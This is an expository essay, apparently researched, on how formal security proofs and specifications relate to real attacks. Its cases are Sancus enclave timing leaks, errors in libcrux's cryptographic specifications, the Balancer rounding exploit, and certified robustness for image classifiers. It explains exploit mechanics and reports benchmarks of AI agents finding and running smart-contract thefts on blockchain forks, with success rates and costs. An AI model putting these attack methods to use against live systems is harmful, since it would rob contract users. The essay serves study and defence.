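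In the designers' model, a forbidden access raises an exception, which immediately hands control to code that the attacker chose. Changing the hardware to match would restore the theorem, but only because interrupts would no longer give the attacker anything extra. The basic attacker, who has no interrupts, could time the exception himself, so some enclaves that had been safe from him would leak too. Busi and colleagues thought it safer for the processor to ignore forbidden accesses where possible, but that design would need a new proof. They reported the attacks to the Sancus developers and discussed repairs with them.

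### What ALVIE's guarantee is worth

If ALVIE finds no attack, the reliability of that result can be calculated. Each of the four models has, with at least 99% probability, an error rate of at most 1%. Since 0.99⁴ is about 0.96, the comparison has, with at least 96% probability, at least a 96% chance of being free of error.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The error rate measures how often the learned model is wrong about sequences that ALVIE draws at random, but an attacker chooses a sequence deliberately. An attack that depends on one rare sequence could fall within the tolerated 1%. The guarantee also covers only the actions that the user listed. DMA is not among them, and Busi and colleagues excluded all the 2022 attacks that relied on missing attacker abilities. The guarantee also assumes that a finite-state machine can describe the processor's behaviour under the listed actions.

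Still, ordinary testing could not give such assurance. A leak is a difference between two runs, each of which may look correct by itself, and no finite set of tests can rule out every difference. The search also took only about an hour for simple cases and a couple of days for larger ones, on a server with 42 processors.

### A flaw in the model itself

Up to this point the attackers had assumed the Sancus model was correct and looked for flaws in the hardware. In *Exceptions Prove the Rule*, Busi, Degano and colleagues (2024) examined the model's rule for exceptions, which the hardware would have to follow if the developers removed the resets. They found a pair of enclaves for which the theorem is false.

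The two enclaves run the same code with different secrets, and both attempt a forbidden write. If the secret is zero, the code attempts the write immediately with a six-cycle instruction. Otherwise, it waits two cycles and then attempts the write with a four-cycle instruction. Under the published rule, the exception takes effect when the offending instruction ends. That is six cycles after the branch in both cases, so an attacker without interrupts cannot tell the two cases apart.

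An attacker who can use interrupts schedules one for the first cycle after the branch. If the secret is not zero, the interrupt arrives during a harmless one-cycle instruction and its handler runs. If the secret is zero, the interrupt arrives during the forbidden write, which raises an exception that cancels the waiting interrupt, and a different handler runs. The team confirmed the attack both in the model and on the public hardware code.

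Their repair changes one expression in the model so that the clock for an exception stops at the start of the offending instruction. The two cases then differ by 2 cycles even for an attacker without interrupts. As with the resets, the repair makes the theorem true again by giving the weaker attacker an ability, and the secret in this enclave is no safer. The model's rule for instructions that the processor cannot decode already counted time this way, so the inconsistency had been in print since January 2020. Nobody reported it for more than four years, although five of the seven people who eventually did had helped write the original proof.

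Busi and colleagues concluded that proofs like this one need software to check them. A proof checker would have rejected the false step. But it would still accept a correct proof about a model that doesn't match the real processor, so it could not have caught the seven-cycle instruction. Machine checking also doesn't protect against a specification that states the wrong thing, as happened in the cryptographic library libcrux.

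In 2025 a team at KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of the Sancus work takes place, adapted a tool for checking enclaves on Intel chips to examine Sancus enclaves. Another team there that year studied small enclave systems of this type, found timing leaks in library functions, compilers and cryptographic hardware, and used them to inject forged messages. A proof that interrupts add no leaks does not cover these leaks, because they can exist without interrupts.

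### Would the device alone have been enough?

Researchers could have found some of the flaws by experiment. An attacker with a Sancus chip could time every instruction and discover the one that takes 7 cycles. ALVIE's learning method does not read the source code. The same research community has also found attacks on closed designs. Van Bulck's slides cover attacks on Intel's proprietary enclaves and on a memory-protection feature that Texas Instruments builds into its MSP430 chips.

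The researchers learned from the published proof which experiments were worth doing. Five of the seven mismatches contradict a restriction or an assumption stated in the 2020 paper: the 6-cycle limit on instructions, the limit to a single enclave, and the bans on outside memory, on re-entry and on changing the interrupt settings. A reader could test each of these on the processor. Someone with only the chip would have to discover that a 7-cycle instruction matters, and nothing about the chip suggests that it does. The theorem was also the source of the property that ALVIE checks and of its pair of attackers. Without the theorem, the tool's developers would have had no reason to make it compare a world with interrupts to one without them.

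The hardware code made the search cheap and private. Bognar and colleagues ran all their attacks on a cycle-accurate simulation of the processors. ALVIE's experiments also ran on a simulator generated from the hardware code, so ALVIE was "black-box" only in the sense that it did not read that code. An attacker could have done the same without buying a chip, and the results would have applied to the hardware itself, not just to a model of it. The payment-card researchers could get results for the real system only by making purchases in shops.

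How much a hostile stranger would have gained is harder to judge, because few of the people who searched Sancus for flaws were strangers to it. Van Bulck and Piessens had both worked on the 2020 proof, and Busi was its first author. VRASED is a better test because none of the people who attacked it in 2022 had designed it. They broke its proved properties with the help of material its designers had released. However, the drone software in DARPA's HACMS programme withstood attackers who had its source code, so full disclosure doesn't always lead to a successful attack.

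The designers of interruptible Sancus put their implementation online with the proof. Bognar and colleagues thanked the designers of Sancus and VRASED for making their systems open source, then released their own attacks with everything needed to rerun them. This posed little risk to the public because Sancus is a research prototype. Releasing similar attacks on a processor used in millions of cars would have given criminals a working way to exploit hardware that nobody can patch quickly.

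The group behind VRASED had also built at least three later systems that used its code and relied on its security arguments. Bognar and colleagues warned that the attacks might work on these systems too, and demonstrated one on a derived system called APEX. They released patches for the flaws they had found, but warned that the patches did not address the root causes and could not rule out further vulnerabilities. ALVIE's two new attacks worked on the version of Sancus with all of those patches.

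## libcrux: errors inside a published specification

Cryspen, a company specialising in verified software, uses a proof checker on libcrux, its open-source cryptographic library, whereas the Sancus designers wrote their proof on paper. In February 2026, Nadim Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software, which audits cryptographic code, reported errors in the specification that Cryspen checks the library against.

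### A sorting program that returns nothing

A proof checker compares a program with a written specification. It can't tell whether the author wrote down what he meant. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, in *IronSpec*, illustrate this with a sorting routine:

```
Input:        any list of numbers
Requirement:  no number in the output is larger than the next one
Program:      return the empty list
```

An empty list has no numbers out of order, so the program meets the requirement and the checker accepts the proof. The specification is missing the requirement that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. A specification can require too much as well. If this one also required the output to be identical to the input, no program could satisfy it for an unsorted list.

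The same kind of mistake occurred in a verified smart contract (a program that holds and moves money on a blockchain). In January 2022 Notional Finance found a double-spending vulnerability in the contract, which was already in use. Part of the specification was true whatever the program did, so the proof passed.

### What the libcrux proofs cover

libcrux includes ML-KEM, a method by which two parties agree on a secret key over an open network, and ML-DSA, a method for digital signatures. The US standards institute NIST has standardised both, and they are meant to withstand quantum computers. Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM*, describe how Cryspen verifies its code, which is in the programming language Rust. A tool called hax translates the code into F*, a language for machine-checked proofs. The team then proves that the code never panics (Rust's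 term for aborting on an unexpected error) and that it computes the function in the specification.

These proofs leave out a good deal of the library. Cryspen's *libcrux library*, the product page, promises verification for "large sections of its codebase". For older algorithms, Cryspen takes code from HACL*, an earlier verified library, and adds hand-written Rust that has no proofs. F* also lets a developer "admit" a module, which means accepting its claims without checking them. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) points out that the public build file for ML-DSA lists 27 modules for full checking, mostly arithmetic and encoding, and admits the rest. The admitted modules include the main routines for signing and for verifying signatures. (CE Labs is a spin-off that Cryspen formed after the dispute.)

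### The dispute of February 2026

The first bug in the dispute dates from November 2025, when Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same input on different computers. According to GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025), the fault was in an unverified fallback for chips that lack a certain instruction.

Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (5 February 2026) accused Cryspen of fixing that bug without telling its users. The post also described four new vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs, and Symbolic Software later added a fifth. In one, a message counter returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the encryption would reuse values that must never repeat. In another, the verified decryption code correctly reported a bad message, but the unverified code around it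 discarded the report and crashed.

Cryspen's co-founder replied on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He wrote that the guarantees cover only the verified modules and that libcrux was still a pre-release. In his experience, bugs in such projects appear mostly in the unverified parts, and proofs let reviewers concentrate on those. He admitted that he had written the faulty fallback. He added, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code", and said he would be very interested to hear of one.

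Symbolic Software complained that this reply ignored four of the six known vulnerabilities, including the counter. It also says that Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes, and that Cryspen's chief executive copied them into the library under his own name four days later. Bhargavan's post doesn't discuss this. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that takes Kobeissi's side, quotes Bhargavan as later telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories." Both firms had a commercial interest in the argument, since Symbolic Software sells audits and Cryspen sells verified software.

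### Two wrong formulas and a false lemma

Symbolic Software published *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* the same day, in response to Bhargavan's invitation. The paper reported two errors in the ML-KEM specification and one in a correctness proof.

The first is a rounding error. ML-KEM shortens some numbers to d bits before sending them, and the receiver expands them again. To expand x, the receiver multiplies it by 3329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. One can round a division by N by adding N/2 beforehand and then dropping the remainder, so the correct formula is

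⌊(3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

The specification added 1664 instead, whatever the value of d. That is half of 3329, rounded down, and it belongs in the shortening step, which divides by 3329. With d = 4, expanding 0 should give 0, but the specification gave 1664/16 = 104. Symbolic Software exaggerates in claiming that the two formulas disagree on every input for all five values of d that it lists. With d = 11, they agree on about two-thirds of inputs, including 0.

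The second error involves a transform that ML-KEM uses to multiply polynomials quickly. After multiplying, an implementation has to reverse the transform before adding anything to the result. The specification omitted this step for one of the two parts of an encrypted message, but included it for the other part and for decryption.

The proof depends on a false lemma, an intermediate claim that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4095, fit into a single bit. Symbolic Software thinks somebody copied the line from the proof for one-bit numbers and didn't change it.

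Symbolic Software says the Rust code was right where the specification was wrong. Here the code and the specification disagree, whereas the sorting program passes because it does what its faulty specification allows. A full attempt to prove that the Rust code matches its specification would therefore have failed and exposed both errors, but Symbolic Software says nobody made one. The build admits the module that links the ML-KEM encryption code to its specification and, by default, the module with the false lemma.

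Bhargavan, by contrast, wrote that Cryspen reverifies all the code before merging any change. Both accounts could be true if the automatic check includes admitted modules, which pass regardless of their contents.

HACL* is a better example of errors that a proof cannot catch. Bhargavan reports that twice in the project's nine years, the team found bugs in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. Presumably the proofs had passed because the code matched the faulty specification.

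### Which findings were in verified code

The February posts also covered ML-DSA. An ML-DSA signature contains numbers that must stay below a limit (130,994 in the smallest version). libcrux compared them with 262,066, but the format can't hold a number above 131,072, so the check could never fail. A malicious signer could therefore make signatures that libcrux would accept and a correct implementation would reject. A second check, in the code that unpacks a signature before verification, tested the wrong variable. Symbolic Software suggests this could help a forger, but the post doesn't demonstrate a forgery.

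In the third ML-DSA finding, the specification of a multiplication instruction multiplies x by itself instead of by y. F* could not detect the error because the file hides the definition from the solver and states the facts about it as assumptions.

Official records confirm some of the repairs. GitHub's *GHSA-435G-FCV3-8J26* (2026), Cryspen's own advisory, lists the removal of a duplicated step in key generation that had slightly reduced the randomness of keys. NIST's *CVE-2026-76234* (2026) records that Cryspen also fixed the decryption crash.

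| Finding | Where it was | Effect on the running code | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different results on different chips | Unverified fallback | Wrong shared keys, invalid signatures | Version 0.0.4 |
| The five in the first post | Unverified code | From slightly less random keys to reused encryption values | Official records confirm two; Symbolic Software says Cryspen adopted its fixes |
| Two faulty ML-DSA checks | Admitted modules | Accepts signatures that the standard forbids | 4 March 2026 |
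| Two wrong ML-KEM formulas | Specification | None | None reported |
| The lemma about 12-bit numbers | Proof | None | None reported |
| The wrong multiplication | Specification | None | None reported |

The last four findings are bugs "in the verified code" only if that phrase includes specifications and proofs, as it does for Symbolic Software. Bhargavan probably meant only code that runs, which none of the four affects. Symbolic Software notes that Cryspen's documentation listed the module with the false lemma as fully verified, although the file's own header claimed less.

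*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) counts thirteen bugs, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but judged that the two projects differ considerably in how they document what they have proved and whether they run the proofs routinely.

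An attacker would have gained little from the four errors in specifications and proofs, because the running code didn't contain them. The build file was more useful because it identifies the unproved modules, and both faulty ML-DSA checks were in such modules. An attacker could have compared those modules with the public standard and kept the result secret. Someone with only the source code could have made the same comparison, but would have had more to read.

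### Testing the specification itself

Symbolic Software says its three ML-KEM findings took "one fork and a careful read". Goldweber and colleagues developed IronSpec to make such searches more systematic. Its automatic check flags routines whose specification doesn't relate the output to the input, as in the sorting example.

Developers can also write small proofs about particular values. For example, they could check whether a sorting specification allows [1, 42, 100] as the output for the list [1, 6, 7, 2], which the faulty one does. Checking that expanding 0 gives 0, as it must, would have caught Cryspen's rounding error.

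Once a proof is finished, IronSpec can make the specification slightly stricter and rerun the proof. Suppose it adds the rule that a sorted list must be as long as the original. If the proof of a sorting program still passes, the program does more than the old specification required, and the author may have forgotten to require it. A person has to judge each case, because specifications often leave things open on purpose. The method may also miss an error that appears in both the program and the specification.

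Goldweber and colleagues tested fourteen specifications. Six were their own, two contained artificial bugs, and six came from real verified systems, including an Amazon encryption library and a formal specification of the Ethereum 2.0 protocol. They found ten bugs in the real specifications, with at least one in each system.

In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do this kind of search. They took 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects, each with a known repair. An agent wrote a formal specification for each repair, and other agents then attacked the specifications. Some looked for an input on which the correct program's output did not match the specification, a test that Cryspen's rounding formula would have failed. Others wrote wrong programs and submitted them to the verifier. If a wrong program passed, the specification was too weak, and the agent that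 wrote it had to revise it. The benchmark includes the test programs, so anyone can rerun these attacks.

The team also measured how well Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, writes specifications when given only the bug report and the code. Three auditing agents judged each specification, and on average 56% passed. In about 4% of cases, the auditors could get the verifier to accept a wrong version of a function that the specification described. In 42.5% of cases, the specification left out part of the behaviour that the repair required. Someone searching an AI-written specification for weaknesses would therefore do best to look first for what it omits. Ma and colleagues caution that the auditors are also language models, so their verdicts are evidence but not proof.

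In the same experiment, giving the model a correct specification raised the share of its repairs that passed the projects' hidden tests from 85.0% without help to 95.1%. The share did not improve when the model wrote its own specification.

AI-written specifications can also be too long for anyone to read closely. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes a project in which engineers and AI agents drafted specifications for Signal's encryption library. The drafting produced about 1.2 million lines of Lean, and the proof that the compiled program matches them took another 5.3 million. During the proof work, an agent flagged 1% of the codebase for human review.

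Developers can run all these searches before they publish, while attackers have to wait for the release. Apple verified its ML-KEM and ML-DSA code before publishing it with proofs in May 2026. Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026) reports that the work uncovered a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA that could have produced wrong output in rare cases. Apple fixed it before deployment. An old release stays available, however, so attackers can search it again whenever better tools appear, and developers who want to find errors first have to repeat the search too.

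## Balancer: public contracts that anyone can rehearse against

Cryspen and Apple could choose when to release their code and proofs, but developers who put a smart contract on a public blockchain can't, because outsiders can copy the program as soon as it holds money. On 3 November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million from contracts belonging to Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange, and to projects that had copied its code. Three years earlier, a verification firm had proved properties that were meant to keep such contracts solvent.

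### Copying a blockchain

A blockchain is a record of balances and programs that many computers keep in identical copies. The programs are called smart contracts. To use one, a person sends a transaction that names the contract, one of its functions and the inputs. Every computer then runs that function and updates its copy. The copies stay identical only if all the computers have the same program and data, so neither can be secret.

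The programs are public in compiled form, which is hard for people to read, but many developers also publish the source code. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 541 real attacks on contracts for *CyberChainBench* and found published source code for 79% of them. For the rest, an attacker had only the compiled program.

Anyone can also download the state of a blockchain at a chosen moment and continue from it in a private copy, called a fork. On a fork, testers can give themselves any amount of money, attack a contract, and start again if the attack fails. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) explain in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that Ethereum and similar blockchains process one transaction at a time, and that the same transactions from the same starting point always give the same result. An attack that succeeds on a fresh fork will therefore succeed on the real blockchain, unless someone else's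 transaction changes the relevant balances first.

A fork runs the implementation itself, with the real balances, whereas the payment-card model left out the banks' private checks. The live attempt is also less risky than flying a drone at a fence, because a transaction either completes or has no effect. A thief who fits the whole attack into one transaction loses little more than a fee if it fails.

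### What Certora had proved

Balancer keeps pools of two or more cryptocurrencies. Depositors supply the currencies and receive shares in the pool. Traders swap one currency for another at a price set by a formula in the contract. Most of the pools the attacker emptied held currencies that trade at a steady rate against each other, such as ether and a token that represents ether deposited elsewhere.

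In 2022 Certora, a firm that verifies contracts, examined these pools with its proof tool and by hand. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) lists the two properties it proved:

- The shares of all users together never exceed the total number of shares.
- Nobody can create new shares without a corresponding rise in the pool's total assets.

Neither property limits what a trader can get out of a swap, which is where the flaw was. When a trader asks for a fixed amount of one currency, the contract multiplies that amount by an exchange rate to express it in a common unit. It rounds the result down when it should round up, so it charges for slightly less than the trader receives.

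Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security firm OpenZeppelin, give figures from the attack. At an exchange rate of about 1.058, a request for 17 of a token's smallest units comes to 17.98. The contract rounded this down to 17, which removed the whole 5.8% that the exchange rate should have added. An ordinary trade of 17 whole tokens is 17 followed by eighteen zeros in the smallest units, so the same rounding is far too small to matter.

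### How half a coin becomes half the pool

Such errors can add up, as in a hypothetical pool that trades red and blue coins. A red coin is worth 1.5 blue ones, but the contract counts only whole coins. To avoid a loss, it should round the price of one red coin up to 2 blue coins, but it rounds down and charges 1. A trader who buys two red coins one at a time pays 2 blue coins and can sell the pair back for 3, gaining half a blue coin per purchase.

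If he buys 1,001 red coins at once, he pays 1,501 blue coins instead of 1,501.5. He again gains half a coin, but that is only about 0.03% of the price.

Half a coin is a small gain, especially in real pools, where the smallest unit is usually a billionth of a billionth of a token. The large profit comes from the shares. Suppose the pool holds coins worth 1,000 blue coins and has issued 1,000 shares, so each share is worth 1 blue coin. Like Balancer, the pool lets a trader owe shares until the end of a series of trades.

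| Step | Coins in the pool | Shares, net of the loan | Attacker's coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| He trades in 900 borrowed shares for 900 coins | 100 | 100 | 900 |
| He makes 100 small purchases that gain half a coin each | 50 | 100 | 950 |
| He buys 900 shares at half a coin each and repays the loan | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |

The small purchases gained him only 50 coins. But the pool was nearly empty, so they halved the price of a share, and he then bought 900 shares at that price. If he had made the same purchases when the pool was full, it would have lost 5% of its coins.

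The theft breaks neither of Certora's properties. The depositors own the same 1,000 shares as before, and the 900 new shares brought 450 coins into the pool.

The real attack followed this pattern. According to Brener and colleagues, the attacker used borrowed shares to reduce the pools' balances to tiny amounts, then repeatedly made small, badly rounded trades, often taking 17 units when the pool had 18. In a fuller pool, a check inside the price formula would have rejected such large shifts.

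In hindsight, Certora named two properties that would have caught the flaw. One is that swapping one currency for another and back never yields more than the trader started with. The other is that nothing a user does can lower the value of a share. The invented pool breaks both, because 2 blue coins become 3 and a share falls from 1 coin to half a coin.

Even with the missing properties, the proofs might not have caught the flaw. Certora says that it had simplified the pools' arithmetic to make the proofs manageable, and that this can hide small rounding errors. If the simplified arithmetic had no rounding, the two extra properties would have passed as well. For Balancer's next version, v3, Certora proved a there-and-back property, though again on simplified pools, and added tests where the calculations were too complex for a proof. Trail of Bits independently confirmed that v3 did not have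 the flaw.

### Four years of reviews

Balancer's explanation, as reported in ForkLog's *Balancer Team Identifies Cause of $128 Million Hack*, agrees with Certora's and OpenZeppelin's. Delayed settlement let the pools' contents fall below a safe minimum, and rounding errors then accumulated. The security firms also had reputations to defend, and much of what they wrote is about which parts of the code they had been hired to examine.

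OpenZeppelin audited Balancer v2 twice in 2021. In a source code comment at the time, Balancer's developers acknowledged that the contract always rounded down. They wrote that the effect should be minimal, and that there was no error unless a later programmer replaced the function that supplies the conversion factor. In the pools OpenZeppelin audited, the factor only adjusted for the number of decimal places. In July 2021 Balancer's developers replaced the function in another type of pool with one that included exchange rates. On 20 September, ten days after OpenZeppelin's second audit ended, they did the same for the type of pool that later suffered most of the attack.

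A programmer had to remember that comment when writing new code. In a verified system, it would have been a listed assumption, and a program could have checked whether the new code still satisfied it.

Trail of Bits came closest to preventing the theft. Its *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* says that the firm's October 2021 review reported the same flaw in a related type of pool, with "undetermined severity", because the reviewers could not tell whether anyone could exploit it there. The reviewers recommended automated testing of every rounding direction. In September 2022, the firm reviewed the pools that were later attacked, but the arithmetic library was outside the scope of its contract.

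Trail of Bits adds that few people in the industry worried about rounding in 2021, because that year's largest thefts came from stolen keys and faulty access controls. That changed in 2023, when a rounding flaw let thieves empty the lending service Hundred Finance. Attackers later used the same flaw against several other projects, including Sonne Finance in 2024.

### Did the attacker read the specification?

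There is no evidence that the attacker used Certora's properties. Certora, Trail of Bits, OpenZeppelin and the Balancer forum's proposal on the rescued money don't suggest it, and they don't say how the attacker prepared. However, trades fitted so closely to the rounding would have been hard to find without a rehearsal.

A thief could have learned from the properties that nobody had proved anything about the price of a single swap. This would have helped, but the price calculation is an obvious place to look in an exchange, and by 2025 thieves had used rounding flaws to steal from other projects. The comment in the source code was a much better clue, because it identified the function that rounded the wrong way and the change that would make this dangerous.

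The payment-card thieves of 2010 and 2011 seem to have followed a published attack rather than a formal specification. The thefts that followed the Hundred Finance attack look similar, because every successful attack on a contract leaves a public record that others can study. It is still unclear whether any crime has relied on a released formal specification, and thieves rarely explain their methods.

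### AI agents that rehearse thefts

In a 2025 project of Anthropic and the research training programme MATS, Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how well AI agents can find attacks using a fork. Their benchmark, SCONE-bench, consists of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The agent receives the contract's source code, a fork of its blockchain, a million simulated coins and 60 minutes. It succeeds if the attack it writes makes a profit of at least 0.1 coins, a threshold that excludes trivial profits from price differences.

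This test needs no formal specification. It checks the same property for every contract, that an outsider cannot profit, and the fork shows at once whether an attack breaks it. Someone attacking the drone or Sancus first had to work out what counted as a failure, and a published property helped with that, but a thief looking at a contract already knows what counts as one.

Ten models, with eight attempts each, together broke 207 of the 405 contracts, or 51%, and took $550.1 million in simulated money. Some of the models' training data may have included accounts of these thefts. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked separately at contracts attacked after the models' knowledge cutoffs, when their training data ends. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together broke 19 of these 34 contracts, or 56%, worth up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 has a later cutoff than the others, and it broke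 13 of the 20 contracts attacked after that date.

A year earlier, agents had exploited only 2% of the later contracts. Xiao and colleagues also report that the money taken in simulation doubled every 1.3 months, but that rate depends heavily on two contracts, which account for 92% of the total.

All 405 contracts were known to have a flaw, but a thief wouldn't know that, so on 3 October 2025 the team ran two of the models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. It chose these from 9.4 million contracts on one blockchain, keeping those that issued a standard kind of token and had recent trades, published source code and at least $1,000 available for trading.

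Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. One contract had a function meant only to calculate a user's reward, but it also credited the reward every time somebody called it. The other contract let anyone withdraw fees if the token's creator had not named a recipient.

| GPT-5's scan of 2,849 contracts | |
|---|---|
| Total cost | $3,476 |
| Average cost per contract | $1.22 |
| Average cost per flaw found | $1,738 |
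| Average simulated takings per flaw | $1,847 |
| Average profit per flaw | $109 |

This is a small return, but most of the money was spent on contracts in which GPT-5 found nothing, and an attacker who could rule those out in advance would earn much more. Xiao and colleagues suggest sorting contracts by patterns in the compiled code. For the few contracts that have a formal specification, the list of unproved properties might serve the same purpose.

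The researchers never attacked a live contract, but other people found both flaws. A stranger took the money out of the first contract and returned it to its owners while the team was still arranging a rescue. A thief took about $1,000 from the second contract four days after the agent had found the flaw.

### Why later benchmarks disagree

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a benchmark of 117 serious flaws, most of them from public auditing competitions. On the tasks where agents try to steal money, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0%, and GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33.3%. The attacks run on an empty private blockchain, without the balances and other contracts of a real one. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the data and found at least four flaws labelled high severity that nobody could exploit in practice.

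Peng and colleagues then tried five agents on 22 real thefts that took place after all the models' release dates. Each agent got a fork from just before the theft and no hints. None completed a profitable attack in any of the 110 trials, although in a separate test the best agent identified 65% of the flaws.

Agents did much worse in Peng and colleagues' tests than on SCONE-bench, even though the models were mostly newer. This is probably partly because SCONE-bench gives agents a large starting balance and a tool that finds the best route for converting tokens, while Peng and colleagues required them to gather what the attack needed. Peng and colleagues conclude that agents cannot replace human auditors. One of them works for BlockSec, a blockchain security firm with a commercial interest in that conclusion, but they published their data and scripts.

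CyberChainBench, from June 2026, falls between these results. Its agents work on forks and know in advance which function is faulty and what kind of flaw it has. On 200 past thefts, GPT-5.5 took on average 43.7% of what the real thief had taken, at $2.39 per case. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.6% at $0.37. Given only the contract's address, GPT-5.5 correctly named the flaw and the function in 37.5% of cases.

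| Test | Starting point | Result of the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, later contracts | Fork, source code, a million coins | Three models together broke 19 of 34 |
| EVMbench | Empty private blockchain, source code | Best agent scored 71.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | Fork from just before the theft, no hints | None of 110 trials succeeded |
| CyberChainBench | Fork, faulty function and type of flaw named | Best agent took 43.7% of the original profit |

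Agents steal from real contracts only in the two tests that use forks and give them the most help. CyberChainBench tells agents roughly what a reader could learn from a precise warning about a weak point, such as Balancer's comment. It never ran the attacks without that help, so its results don't show how much the warning helped. All four tests used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and current agents would probably do better.

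### The defenders' rehearsal

Developers can run the same search before they put a contract on the blockchain, when it holds no money and they can still change it. Xiao and colleagues released SCONE-bench partly for this purpose, arguing that thieves have strong reasons to build such tools anyway. Trail of Bits advises developers to write down a property for every rounding decision, test all the properties automatically, and add tests whenever another project is robbed.

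OpenAI noticed that agents looking for flaws sometimes stopped after finding the first one. This is a problem for defenders, who need to find every flaw, but it would not hinder a thief who needs only one.

For years Balancer offered bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but it did not learn of this one in time. It had also adopted the Safe Harbor agreement, which covers attacks that have already begun, according to the documentation of the cryptocurrency service Lido. The agreement lets outsiders take money out of a contract before the thief does, provided that they return it. Balancer's terms offered people who proved their identity a reward of 10% of the rescued money, up to $1 million per rescue, according to *Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks* by Xeonus and 0xDanko. Outsiders saved about $3.9 million this way, and some gave up the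 reward by not identifying themselves.

Developers often can't repair a flawed contract once it is in use, because by default nobody can change it. This reassures customers who fear that the developers might rewrite the contract and take their money. To allow repairs, developers can add a proxy, a second contract that passes each request to a program they can replace. Only 153 of the 541 contracts in CyberChainBench had one. Some developers also keep the power to pause a contract for a limited time, but that time had run out for the Balancer pools that the attacker hit, according to TodayOnChain's *Balancer identifies rounding error as root cause of multi-chain DeFi exploit*.

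Agents are also worse at repairing contracts than at stealing from them. In CyberChainBench, a repair has to stop the original attack and still let legitimate users' past transactions go through. GPT-5.5 managed this in 23.4% of the 94 cases that allowed the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 98.9% of the attacks, but nearly all its repairs also blocked legitimate users, so only 1.1% passed.

Some software companies have reacted to AI-driven searches by closing their source code. Doing so would help less for contracts, because the compiled program stays public.

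A project that cannot repair or pause a contract can try to take the money out before a thief does. Certora and Balancer did this for a group of older pools with the same weakness and saved $4.1 million. Based on the block numbers in the forum proposal, the rescue came about nine days after the theft. Detailed explanations of the flaw had been public for days by then, but apparently no thief had got to those pools first.

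Other rescuers had powers that an ordinary software company lacks. StakeWise, which issues one of the stolen tokens, took back about $19 million of it. Rekt's *Balancer* reports that Berachain, a blockchain whose exchange had copied Balancer's code, made an emergency change to the blockchain itself to undo the damage. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the total recovered at about $45 million out of more than $125 million.

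Balancer never regained its business. *DeFi stalwart Balancer mulls shutdown after $130M hack* (Harrison, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the chief executive of the company behind the exchange proposed closing it in stages.

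## Image classifiers: robustness certificates that guide the attacker

Some image classifiers issue a certificate with every label, stating how much the picture can change before its label might change too. An attacker can therefore see how close a failed attempt came, whereas rehearsing a theft on a copy of a blockchain shows him only whether each attempt works.

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes such as "cat" and "lorry". Researchers have known for more than a decade that changes too small for people to notice can make the network label a picture differently. They call a picture altered this way an adversarial example. To make one, an attacker typically computes the network's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to lower the current label's score fastest, and adjusts the pixels accordingly in small steps.

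Developers responded with defences against the known attacks, and new attacks defeated most of them. Certified robustness is an attempt to end this cycle. For a given picture, the defender proves that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's label, whatever method the attacker uses.

### A radius from random noise

The size of a change is usually its ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 is enough to turn one black pixel white or to change 100 pixels by 0.1 each.

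Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a formula for the certified distance that works for networks of any size. In randomised smoothing, the defender adds random noise to many copies of the picture, runs the network on each copy, and reports the commonest label. The formula uses these symbols:

- σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value.
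- p_A is the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the commonest label.
- p_B is the probability that it gives a noisy copy the second commonest label.
- Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve lies below z. Φ⁻¹ reverses this, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

If an attacker changes the picture by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by d. When the cloud is wide compared with d, its old and new positions overlap so much that the vote can't change by a lot. The worst case for the defender is a network whose boundaries between labels are flat and lie at right angles to the attacker's change. In that direction the noise is an ordinary bell curve, so the share of copies with the original label falls from p_A to

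Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

and the runner-up's share rises from p_B to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ)

The original label keeps its lead as long as the first number is larger than the second. Solving for d gives the certified radius, R:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

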